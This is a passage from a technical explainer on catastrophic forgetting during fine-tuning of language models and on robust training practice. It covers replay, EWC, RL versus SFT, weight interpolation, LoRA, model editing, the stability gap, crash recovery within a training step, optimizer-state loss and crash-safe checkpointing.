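Replay mixes examples of old tasks into the new training data, so that each step also follows the gradient of the old loss. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, show why this can be necessary even when a model starts with perfect old behaviour. They describe a model as a mixture that produces old behaviour with probability β and new behaviour with probability 1 − β. If the two do not overlap and the model has already learned both exactly, the loss on new data alone is

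log[1/(1 − β)]

The loss is 0.69 when β is 0.5, 0.11 when β is 0.1, and zero when β is zero. Training removes the old behaviour completely because keeping it never lowers the loss on the new data. If a fraction r of the examples come from the old task, the loss is lowest at β = r.

The mixture calculation ignores the prompt. A real language model can give old answers to old questions and new answers to new ones, so 10% old data does not literally preserve 10% of old behaviour. The calculation still explains why a model can lose a skill even when nothing in the new data contradicts it.

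Replay requires the old data, and a company that adapts someone else's model rarely has it. Even complete replay leaves some damage. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to sort requests to a virtual assistant into 60 types. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pre-trained model on those 1,000 plus 500 more. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4%, but 3.3% of the test requests went from right to wrong. Schumann and colleagues call these 1→0 transitions negative flips.

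### Holding important weights in place

Without the old data, a developer can try to protect the weights that old tasks depend on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the new loss:

(λ/2) Σ F_i(θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ*_i is the old value of weight i, θ_i is its current value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how sensitive the model's old answers are to that weight. To estimate it, the software takes the derivative of the log-probability of each old answer with respect to the weight, squares it, and averages over the old examples. The penalty barely restricts a weight with a small F_i.

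The penalty approximates the damage formula from the previous section, with F in place of the curvature. In that section's two-weight example, F = (4, 1) and λ = 1 give a penalty of 0.185, equal to the damage. However, EWC keeps only one value of F per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights. A complete table, with a row and a column for every weight, would have 49 quintillion entries for a 7-billion-weight model.

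In the virtual-assistant test, negative flips fell from 2.8% with ordinary training to 1.6% with EWC, when both started from the old model. They fell from 1.6% to 1.2% on banking requests and from 2.4% to 1.6% on news articles. But training with EWC took 1.9 times as long, plus about one pass through the data to compute F, and the developer has to retrain the model to try another value of λ. The software must also keep θ* and F in memory, which adds 28 GB for a 7-billion-weight model in a 16-bit format.

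Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that these extra arrays and gradient calculations are a serious obstacle for models split across many processors. Their alternative, CPO, estimates a weight's importance from how far it moved during the previous task and penalizes changes to the weights that moved most. After five image-and-text tasks in a row, a 4-billion-weight model trained this way averaged 67.3%, against 55.9% for the best of the other methods. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered much more than the number. No independent group has yet confirmed these results.

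### Training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on answers that somebody else wrote. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general ability fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points after SFT. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains on answers that the current model wrote, which researchers call on-policy data.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Scores on older tests hardly changed as the new skill improved with RL, but they fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

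Their explanation uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

Suppose a question has two right answers. The model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 30%. RL with a right-or-wrong reward can remove the wrong answers and scale up the right ones to about 86% and 14%. The divergence from the original distribution is then log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the SFT examples all use the second answer, training pushes that answer towards 100%, and the divergence approaches log(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both models answer correctly, but SFT has moved the model more than six times as far. Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the correct distribution closest to the starting one.

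They then tested whether the divergence from the old model to the new, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58% in the classifier. The most convincing test used SFT examples designed to keep the divergence as small as possible. SFT on these examples caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL's advantage came from the answers it trained on.

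RL might cause less forgetting than SFT because it trains on the model's own answers, or because it also learns from wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two features separately. A version of RL that used only correct answers still caused little forgetting, while a method that learned from wrong answers written by another model caused about as much as SFT.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes reduced forgetting to on-policy data. SFT on answers generated at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting, but SFT on answers generated once by the starting model was not. The second result is hard to reconcile with the KL argument, because the starting model's own correct answers are, in theory, the correct distribution closest to that model. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular wordings.

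RL needs a reward, but many developers have only example answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both student and teacher. The student is given a question and writes an answer. The teacher is given the same question with an expert's answer, and calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns from the expert's answer without copying its wording.

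With self-distillation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it lost each skill when training moved to the next. In a separate test on natural disasters of 2025, self-distillation led to fully correct answers on 89% of questions, compared with 80% for SFT.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on a model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. The 3-billion-weight model did worse with it than with SFT, while the 14-billion-weight model did seven points better. Big changes of style, such as learning to reason at length before answering, were difficult even for the larger models.

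### Evidence against the KL explanation

RL can still cause a lot of forgetting. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used old datasets that the models already knew from pre-training, so they built a sequence of five recent image-and-text tasks. With GRPO, a common RL algorithm, average accuracy fell from 59.3% when measured right after each task to 48.5% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell about twice as much, from 62.8% to 40.3%. On general image-and-text tests, the original model scored 59.5%, the GRPO version 53.1% and the SFT version 44.9%.

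They argue that *RL's Razor* measured divergence on the wrong prompts. What limits forgetting is the divergence D on prompts from the old tasks:

fall in old-task reward ≤ B√(HD/2)

B is the range of possible rewards and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. Divergence on new prompts can be used in place of D only if the new and old prompts are similar. The limit is very loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and answers can have 1,000 tokens, D must be at most 0.00002 to guarantee that the reward falls by no more than 0.1.

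In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), an RL model retained more old skill than an SFT model, even though the RL model had the larger KL divergence. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used another measure of distance and found in a small experiment that SFT and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far, but the model kept 83% of its old performance after SFT and 95% after distillation. *iSDFT* (2026) cites a study in which on-policy self-distillation increased forgetting.

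Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's theoretical comparison seems to favour RL, but *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the two methods are given different targets. The comparison models SFT as minimizing KL from the data to the model, and RL as minimizing KL from the model to a target. In their mixture, SFT on new data drives β, the model's share of old behaviour, to zero, while RL keeps it at a chosen share α. However, the RL target already includes old behaviour and the SFT data do not. Under the mixture formulas, if both targets include a share α of old behaviour, both methods reach their minimum at β = α.

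Training a model on its own answers usually causes less forgetting than SFT. But a reward for the new task alone does not reward old behaviour, so a developer who needs a particular old skill still has to test it, even if the KL divergence on new-task prompts is small.

### Mixing old weights back in

Interpolation, which merges the old and new weights, is a remedy that can be applied after training. The larger the share α of the old weights, the closer the model stays to the old version. Schumann and colleagues chose α using separate development data and measured negative flips in six updates. All the models in the table were trained on the old and new examples together.

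| Update | Trained from the pre-trained model | Trained from the old model | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant, more examples | 3.3% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Banking, more examples | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| News, more examples | 3.4% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Virtual assistant, new categories | 3.2% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Banking, new categories | 2.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| News, new category | 3.5% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

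In five of the six updates, interpolation cut flips to less than half the figure in the first column. Accuracy stayed within the margin of error except on the assistant's new categories, where it was slightly lower. The developer can change α without retraining, for instance after complaints about an update.

Interpolating between the old and new models requires the new one to be trained starting from the old one. When Schumann and colleagues instead used a new model trained directly from the pre-trained weights, accuracy collapsed partway between the two. That model was three times as far from the old one as a model trained from it would be, and a region of high loss lay in between. A later section explains why some mixtures work.

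The evidence from larger language models is less encouraging. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, averaging at the higher learning rate scored 40.1% on the medical task and 64.4% on general ability, and ordinary SFT at the lower rate beat it on both. Most of Harmon and colleagues' mergers, described earlier, also failed. The classifiers in the 2023 study had to choose one of at most 77 labels, a task that probably tolerates small errors better than writing a long answer.

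### Changing fewer weights

It seems natural that a smaller change to a model should do less harm. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are the usual evidence. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Their product can still alter every entry of W, so LoRA restricts the directions of change more than the number of weights that change.

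Dan Biderman and colleagues summed up the usual finding in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. In an extreme case, Lin and colleagues' test of the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 at the higher learning rate, LoRA left general ability at 56.7%, compared with 33.4% after ordinary SFT, but reached only 17.3% on the medical task, compared with 54.6% for SFT. Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training, so this model had probably not learned much. The LoRA averages in the first table are also doubtful, since Gemma's general score is exactly 12.41% at both rates, which may be an error.

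Other results more directly contradict the idea that changing fewer weights limits forgetting. Schumann and colleagues tested BitFit, which trains only the biases, a tiny share of a model's parameters. When they added categories to the virtual assistant, BitFit caused 3.3% negative flips, compared with 2.4% for full training, and was less accurate. The number of changed weights can also be misleading. In *RL's Razor*, RL seemed to change few weights only because the BF16 format rounded small changes away. Training in a 32-bit format gave the same performance but no longer left most weights unchanged.

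### Editing single facts

Model editing makes the smallest deliberate changes of all. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats one weight matrix W as a lookup table. An internal state k, the key, represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, and the matrix returns Wk. To make the model place the tower in Rome, the software finds an output v that produces that answer and computes

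W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so the update has rank one. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q)/(kᵀC⁻¹k), so an edit also affects facts whose keys overlap with k.

Wanli Yang and colleagues reported in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) that a single ROME edit could ruin a model's performance on ordinary tasks. In *The Fall of ROME* (2024), they traced these collapses to ROME's code, which computed some keys (the vectors that represent the edited subject) with extra text before the subject and others without. ROME's update formula divides by a number calculated from these keys. That number is always positive if the same key is used throughout, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which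 makes the update enormous. Computing all the keys the same way largely solved this problem.

Long sequences of edits are harder to make safe. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Akshat Gupta and colleagues applied both methods repeatedly. The models lost earlier edits and general skills slowly at first, then collapsed abruptly.

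AlphaEdit, which Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to prevent this with a projection. Let the columns of K₀ be keys for knowledge the model should keep. The method calculates a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0 and replaces an edit Δ with ΔP. Then

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the outputs for all those keys stay the same. For example, if every protected key lies along the first of two axes, P removes the first component of any key. An edit with the key (0.6, 0.8) can then work only through the 0.8, and one with the key (1, 0) is impossible. Real keys extend at least slightly in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats the weakest directions as empty, and each edit can still disturb old knowledge a little.

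Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence and preserved the model's general ability much better than earlier methods had. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues extended such sequences to 10,000 edits and found that methods of this family, including AlphaEdit, overfit the edited facts and make the edited matrix grow, which eventually degrades the model.

The usual tests may also have overstated how well edits work, because many of them feed the model parts of the correct answer while it responds. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) tested models without this help and found a success rate of 38.5% for single edits, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work.

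## What happens when training stops partway

Old abilities can drop sharply at the start of a fine-tuning run and recover later. If the run stops during the drop, the model will be worse at old tasks than it was before training and worse than it would have been after the full run.

### The stability gap

Studies of forgetting usually test a model only when it has finished learning a task. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, tested models after every training step. They found that accuracy on old tasks fell abruptly when a new task began and then recovered, partly or completely, a pattern they named the stability gap.

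One experiment varied how different the tasks were. A small network learned to read handwritten digits in three successive tasks, each with the same digits rotated further by a fixed angle. While learning a new angle, it also trained on 1,000 stored examples from earlier ones. The researchers recorded the network's lowest accuracy on each old task at any point after it had learned that task, then averaged these minimums. The average was 94.3% with 10-degree rotations and 69.2% with 80-degree rotations. Accuracy at the end of training fell by only 6.6 percentage points between the same two conditions, so the larger rotation hurt the model far more partway through training than at the end.

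A harder test used photographs of 100 kinds of object, split into 20 tasks. The finished network averaged 32.9% accuracy over all the tasks, but the average minimum on old tasks was 0.5%. When the researchers tested once every 1,000 steps, the lowest average they found was 3.6%, so even fairly frequent tests can miss the bottom of the drop.

### Why replaying old data does not prevent the drop

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into two parts:

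∇L = α∇L_plasticity + (1 − α)∇L_stability

The plasticity gradient improves performance on the new task, and the stability gradient, which comes from replayed examples, protects performance on the old ones. When a new task begins, the network has just finished learning the old tasks, so their loss is near a minimum and the stability gradient is close to zero. The plasticity gradient therefore determines the first steps almost entirely. Once those steps have damaged the old abilities, the stability gradient grows and training repairs the damage.

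A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show this. The old loss is 2a², the new loss is 2(a + b − 1)², and the model trains on their sum with a learning rate of 0.1. The old loss depends only on a, and the new loss is zero whenever a + b = 1. Training starts at a = b = 0, where the old loss is zero.

| Steps | a | b | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
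| 2 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first step raises both weights equally, because the old loss has no gradient yet. The remaining steps bring *a* back to zero. If training had changed only *b*, the old loss would have stayed at zero throughout. The training loss, the sum of the last two columns, falls at every step, so an engineer who watched only that number would see nothing wrong.

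Methods that hold important weights in place also lose performance on old tasks early in training on a new one. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has zero gradient while the weights still have their old values, so it has no effect on the first step. De Lange and colleagues found this temporary drop with EWC, a similar penalty method, and a method that penalizes changes in the model's outputs.

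Accuracy can drop partway through training even when all the old data is replayed, so a limited store of old examples does not explain the drop. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) showed this in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. With full replay on rotated digits, the average minimum accuracy was 86.7% and final accuracy was 97.5%, a gap of more than 10 points. With a limited store, the figures were 83.1% and 91.9%. Hess and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on the path that training takes as well as on the loss it minimizes.

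Their own attempt to change the path mostly failed. They used gradient projection, which checks whether a step would raise the old loss and removes the conflicting part if so:

g′ = g − [(g · g_old)/(g_old · g_old)] g_old

With a limited store of rotated digits, one version of projection raised average minimum accuracy from 83.1% to 84.1% and final accuracy from 91.9% to 93.7%. On a set of photographs, the same version cut final accuracy from 48.6% to 23.9%. The two-weight example suggests why projection helps so little. At the first step g_old is zero, so projection has no conflict to remove.

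Hess and colleagues found no clear gap on photographs when they trained the network for only one pass through the data, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

### Better paths that training does not take

Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same drop in networks that learn by trial and error. The networks learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe the state of the cart and pole, and each of three tasks scrambled them differently, without losing any information. The researchers used the DQN and SAC-D algorithms on a version where the network picks one of a few actions, and DDPG and SAC on a version where it chooses how much force to apply. The networks kept training on every task they had met, in equal proportions.

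With all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks across 50 runs dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully. The researchers had cleared the optimizer state and the stored experience at each switch, and clearing either could have caused the drop, so they repeated the experiment without clearing them. The drop remained, as it did when they reset the settings that control random exploration and when they used an average that is less sensitive to extreme runs.

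They then tested whether a safer route existed between the checkpoints from the end of the first task and the end of the second. They merged the two sets of weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the checkpoints, and measured first-task performance along that line.

With SAC and SAC-D, performance dipped badly during training between the two checkpoints but stayed close to theirs along the whole straight line between them, so an average of the two worked. With DQN and DDPG, performance also dropped sharply along the line, so a good straight path is not guaranteed. A developer whose run has stopped early cannot use such a line anyway, because the second checkpoint does not exist yet.

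### Evidence from language models

The experiments above used small networks, and Gido van de Ven co-wrote all three studies. Other groups have since reported similar drops in language models, though with coarser measurements.

In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained OpenLlama-3B, a model with 3 billion weights, on 50 billion tokens of medical text and tested it every 5 billion tokens. Its average score on medical questions fell over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed the starting level. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, followed the same pattern, as did a 410-million-weight Pythia model that they trained on general web text and tested on common-sense questions.

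A run that stopped at the first of these tests would have used a tenth of its budget and left a model that was worse at medicine than the original. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell steadily on medical articles throughout, so the decline would not have been visible in the loss. A test of the finished model would also have shown only an improvement, from 36.2% to 37.4%.

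Guo and colleagues suggest that the early training steps damage the model's ability to follow instructions, which it needs to answer medical questions. Scores on common-sense questions dipped and recovered in the same way, which is consistent with this explanation. However, the starting model scored about 25% on three of the four medical tests in their main comparison, roughly what guessing among four answers would produce. Those scores had little room to fall, so the dip in the average may mainly reflect the fourth test, or noise.

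More recent work supports the finding that a collapse may barely show in the loss. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted three speech language models to dialects at a range of learning rates. The share of characters the models got wrong rose sharply during training and then fell, but the loss only weakly reflected these changes. Palit and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed a similar pattern, with facts lost and then recovered.

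The last checkpoint before an interruption may also score low just by chance. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that test scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next even in normal pre-training, and that combining several checkpoints makes the scores steadier. None of these studies measured a very large model after every step, so nobody yet knows how large the drop is or how long it lasts in the biggest systems. The safe course is to test an interrupted checkpoint against the old model before anyone uses it.

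### A more gradual switch to new data

Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, try to prevent the drop by changing the loss gradually:

L = (1 − α)L_old + αL_new, with α = min(k/τ, 1)

Here k is the number of steps since the switch and τ is the length of the transition. If τ is 1,000, the new loss has a weight of 0.1 at step 100 and 0.5 at step 500, and from step 1,000 the model trains on the new loss alone. The new loss has little effect on the updates at first, so the old loss can correct small errors before they grow.

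To measure the stability gap, Patil and colleagues trained a network on five tasks, each with two kinds of picture. When they phased each example in and kept replaying old ones, performance dropped much less after each switch between tasks than it did with an abrupt change.

They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model, to follow instructions. Smoothing reduced the loss of general ability compared with an abrupt switch, but so did ordinary replay at a constant rate. Those scores come from the end of training, so they do not show whether smoothing made the intermediate checkpoints safer. Smoothing also needs the old data or a substitute, takes more computation at the start, and slows learning of the new task if the transition lasts too long.

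### A crash inside one training step

Hardware can also fail while the software is changing the weights. In data-parallel training, each machine holds a copy of the model and computes gradients on its share of the batch, and the machines then average their gradients. To save time, most training software updates each layer as soon as its averaged gradient is ready. Gradients become ready in reverse order, starting with the last layer, so if one machine crashes partway through, the others may have updated the last few layers but not the rest.

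A single step is usually small, so this mixture may work almost as well as either version. Problems arise when training continues. If the remaining machines repeat the step, the layers that had already changed receive the same update twice. The machines may also have stopped at different layers, leaving their copies of the model mismatched.

One remedy is to discard everything in memory and reload the last checkpoint, which loses all the work since then. Another is to wait for every layer's gradient before changing any weight, which slows down every step. Zhong, Sheng and colleagues proposed a third in *SWIFT* (2024), which is to undo the partial update. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in its simplest form, updates a weight θ and a running sum m of past gradients:

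m_new = μm_old + g

θ_new = θ_old − ηm_new

The software still has g in memory, so it can reverse both operations:

θ_old = θ_new + ηm_new

m_old = (m_new − g)/μ

For example, if a weight is 0.800 and m = 0.4, g = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the update changes m to 0.86 and the weight to 0.7914. Adding back 0.01 × 0.86 restores the weight to 0.800, and calculating (0.86 − 0.5)/0.9 restores m to 0.4. After the surviving machines have undone the update in every layer they had changed, one of them sends its copy to the replacement machine, and they all repeat the training step.

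The same approach works for Adam but not for AMSGrad, a variant that keeps only the larger of two numbers at each step, because the smaller one can't be recovered. Rounding can also make the restored weights differ slightly from the originals.

Zhong and colleagues killed one of two machines that were training an image classifier with 1.2 billion weights, 50 steps after its last checkpoint. Recovering by undoing and copying took 98.9% less time than reloading the checkpoint and repeating the lost steps. To test for lasting harm, they stopped a machine partway through training a smaller classifier, made one extra update and undid it. Final accuracy did not change, which confirms that the rounding error was harmless in this case. However, they undid only one whole update, in one run with the simpler optimizer, and did not test a crash between layers.

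Undoing a partial update also requires a complete copy of the model on a machine that survived. Many large models are split so that each machine holds different layers. For these, SWIFT records the data that machines send each other and replays it to rebuild the lost part. With several machines sharing the replay, this method cut recovery time by 57% for one model and 76% for another.

### Resuming without the full training state

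Pausing training does no harm by itself if the checkpoint contains the entire training state. But it can be tempting to save only the weights, because Adam's two running averages take up twice as much space as the weights at the same precision. *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026) points out that weights-only checkpoints are the realistic choice on machines with little power or bandwidth. A run resumed from such a checkpoint has the right weights but no record of past gradients.

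To see what this does, consider how Adam computes a step. For each weight it keeps an average m of recent gradients and an average v of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects this bias by dividing them by numbers that depend on the step count t:

m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)

It then changes the weight by

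−ηm̂/(√v̂ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between 1.1 and −0.9. The positive and negative values nearly cancel in m, which stays around 0.1, but their squares do not, so √v̂ is about 1. The ratio of m to √v̂ is about 0.1, so each step moves the weight by roughly a tenth of the learning rate.

Now suppose the run restarts with both averages and the step count at zero. After one gradient, m is (1 − β₁)g and the correction turns it into g. In the same way, v̂ becomes g². The step is therefore

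−ηg/|g|

which is the full learning rate in one direction or the other, whatever the size of the gradient. This happens to every weight whose gradient is not negligible. For the weight in the example, the step is ten times too large, and its direction depends on a single batch. Near a minimum, a step ten times as long in the same direction does about a hundred times the damage.

Restarting can be worse if the optimizer's averages are lost but the step count is kept. Late in training, the bias corrections have almost no effect, so with the usual settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m̂ is 0.1g and √v̂ is about 0.032|g| on the first step. That step is 3.2 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, which is common for language models, it is only 0.45 times the learning rate. *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity* (2026) describes this problem in a method that removes weights during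 training and adds others back. The weights added back have no gradient history, and the loss jumps when they return.

A developer who has lost Adam's running averages can restart with warm-up, lowering the learning rate and then raising it again over the first steps while Adam rebuilds the averages.

Losing only part of the optimizer state is harder to notice. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) tested this by rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form that left its outputs almost unchanged. To imitate a missing shard, the experiment converted Adam's averages to match the new weights in the first half of the layers and left the old averages in the other half. The model's loss immediately afterwards changed by less than 0.0001. After 2,500 more steps, perplexity was 0.056 higher than the roughly 23.9 reached by runs with the correct state. The harm was small, but a test at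 restart would have missed it.

A lost step count also disrupts the learning-rate schedule. Most schedules lower the rate as training goes on. If a run has reduced it to a tenth of its peak and then restarts the schedule, the rate climbs back to ten times what it should be. In plain gradient descent, each step multiplies the distance from a minimum by

1 − ηh

where h is the curvature. If h is 40 and η is 0.01, the factor is 0.6 and the weight approaches the minimum. If η rises to 0.1, the factor is −3, so the weight jumps to the other side and ends up three times as far away. The limit is h = 2/η.

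Adam has a similar limit, but it also depends on v, because a smaller v makes the steps longer. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace sudden jumps in the loss to periods when v keeps shrinking even as the gradients grow. *COPUS* (2026) reports jumps when its software raised the learning rate along with the batch size, before v had caught up. The loss recovered within a few steps, so a brief error may do little lasting harm. A schedule that keeps the rate too high is more serious, since Lin and colleagues' experiments showed how much a high learning rate can reduce general ability. A rate that is too low for the stage of training leaves the model undertrained.

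If a run loses its position in the data, it usually resumes from the start of the data. Suppose a run is planned for 50 billion tokens and stops after 20 billion. If it resumes at the first token and trains for the remaining 30 billion, it sees the first 20 billion twice, the next 10 billion once and the last 20 billion never. The repetition may be harmless. In Guo and colleagues' medical experiments, performance peaked on the fourth pass through a set of 5 billion tokens, although a set of 1 billion led to overfitting sooner. The missing data can matter more, especially if the files are ordered by subject or language, because the model may then never train on some subjects or languages.

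## Saving checkpoints that survive a crash

A run that crashes can resume only if a complete checkpoint is still on disk. Software that writes each new checkpoint over the previous one can lose both, because opening an existing file for writing normally empties it first. For example, a model with 7 billion weights has a checkpoint of about 42 GB (14 GB for the weights and 28 GB for Adam's two averages, stored in the same format). If the process crashes after writing 20 GB, the old checkpoint is gone and the new one is less than half finished.

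### Writing one file safely

A safe write leaves the old checkpoint alone until the new one has proved readable:

1. Write the new checkpoint to a temporary file in the same directory.
2. Flush the file to disk. Operating systems hold written data in memory for a while, so a write command can succeed before anything reaches the disk.
3. Compute a hash of the data and flush that to disk too. A hash is a checksum designed so that two different files practically never share one.
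4. Rename the temporary file to its final name, which should include the step number.
5. Flush the directory, which is the list of file names.
6. Read the new file back, compare it with the hash, and only then delete the old checkpoint.

The rename is atomic, so another program finds either no file under the final name or the whole file. But the rename doesn't guarantee that the file's data is on disk. If the software renames the file before flushing it, a power cut can leave an incomplete file under the final name.

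Many programs reuse a single name, so that the rename itself replaces the old version. This survives a crash, but it discards the old copy before anyone has checked the new one. With a separate name for every step, a crash leaves the following:

| Moment of the crash | What is on disk | What to resume from |
|---|---|---|
| While writing or flushing the temporary file | Old checkpoint, part of a temporary file | Old |
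| Before the hash is on disk | Old checkpoint, a temporary file with nothing to check it against | Old |
| During the rename | Old checkpoint, new one under its temporary or final name | New, if it has its final name and matches its hash |
| Before the directory flush ends | The same, since a power cut can undo the rename | The same |
| Before the check | Both checkpoints | New, if it matches its hash |
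| While deleting the old copy | New checkpoint, perhaps the old one | New |

### Crash and corruption tests on a Mac

Jeon (2025), in *Crash-Consistent Checkpointing for AI Training on macOS/APFS*, tested parts of this procedure on Apple's file system in three modes. The unsafe mode writes files without flushing them, the second flushes each temporary file and then renames it, and the third also flushes the directory. Each checkpoint had a model file, an optimizer file and the random-number state, followed by a manifest with the hash of each file and finally a commit record with the hash of the manifest. A checkpoint was valid only if every file was present and every hash matched.

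Jeon interrupted the unsafe mode 430 times: 400 times after the model file was written, and ten times each before the manifest, partway through it, and before the commit record. None of the 430 checkpoints was usable. This was inevitable because every crash came before the commit record, and a checkpoint without a matching record is invalid by definition. The safer modes would also have left an unfinished checkpoint at those points. Their advantage is that the previous checkpoint survives, but the trials did not measure this, and Jeon did not crash the safer modes.

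The trials also simulated crashes by killing the process. The operating system keeps running and still writes any data it has received, so only a power cut or system crash would show whether flushing helps.

In the corruption trials, Jeon saved 1,600 checkpoints with the safer method, then flipped bits in 400, overwrote part of another 400 with zeros, cut 400 short and left 400 untouched. The checks caught every file with flipped bits, every shortened file and 399 of the 400 partly zeroed files, and they raised no false alarms. The shortened files failed to load, and the file hash caught the rest. In the one missed file, the overwritten part may have already contained only zeros, in which case the overwrite changed nothing.

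Safety cost time, especially in the slowest saves:

| Mode | Median time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.47 ms | 3.02 ms |
| File flush and rename | 3.87 ms (+56.5%) | 6.30 ms (+108.4%) |
| File and directory flush | 4.55 ms (+84.2%) | 20.27 ms (+570.6%) |

Even 20 ms is trivial for a run that saves every half hour. The percentages probably do not apply to real models, though, because these checkpoints held only 192 KB of synthetic data. Writing so little takes almost no time, so the fixed time needed for a flush adds a large percentage. One independent researcher also ran the tests on one file system and one machine at a time, while large runs mostly use Linux clusters with shared storage. Stronger support for the safe write comes from older file-system research, including a 2014 study cited by Jeon that found 60 crash vulnerabilities in popular applications.

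### Checkpoints in many pieces

Large runs save one shard per processor, and renaming files one by one does not make the whole set atomic. Suppose 64 processors are replacing their shards from step 1,000 with shards from step 2,000, and the power fails when 40 have finished. Every file is whole and matches its own hash, but the checkpoint now mixes weights from two different steps.

The remedy is to write each step's shards into a new directory and, once all of them are written, publish a manifest listing every shard's name, size, hash and step number. Loading software can then ignore any directory without a manifest and reject a set with a shard missing or from the wrong step.

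NVIDIA's NeMo AutoModel instead marks unfinished checkpoint directories as in progress. A resuming run skips marked directories and loads the latest complete checkpoint. If an operator explicitly requests a marked directory, the software raises an error. When the resumed run reaches the same step again, it replaces the unfinished directory but never overwrites a published checkpoint.

If a copied directory loses its completion manifest, a good checkpoint looks unfinished, which wastes some work. If it loses an in-progress mark instead, an unfinished checkpoint looks complete. Neither marker shows later damage, so the loader still needs to check the hashes.

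NVIDIA's marker also requires a local or shared file system, so it is unavailable when the software saves to object storage, a type of remote storage that cloud providers commonly offer. In that case, only the model and optimizer shards go to remote storage. The random-number state, the position in the data and the pointer to the latest checkpoint stay on the training machines. If those machines are lost, the exact resume described in the previous section is no longer possible. NVIDIA recommends a file system for anyone who needs an exact resume.

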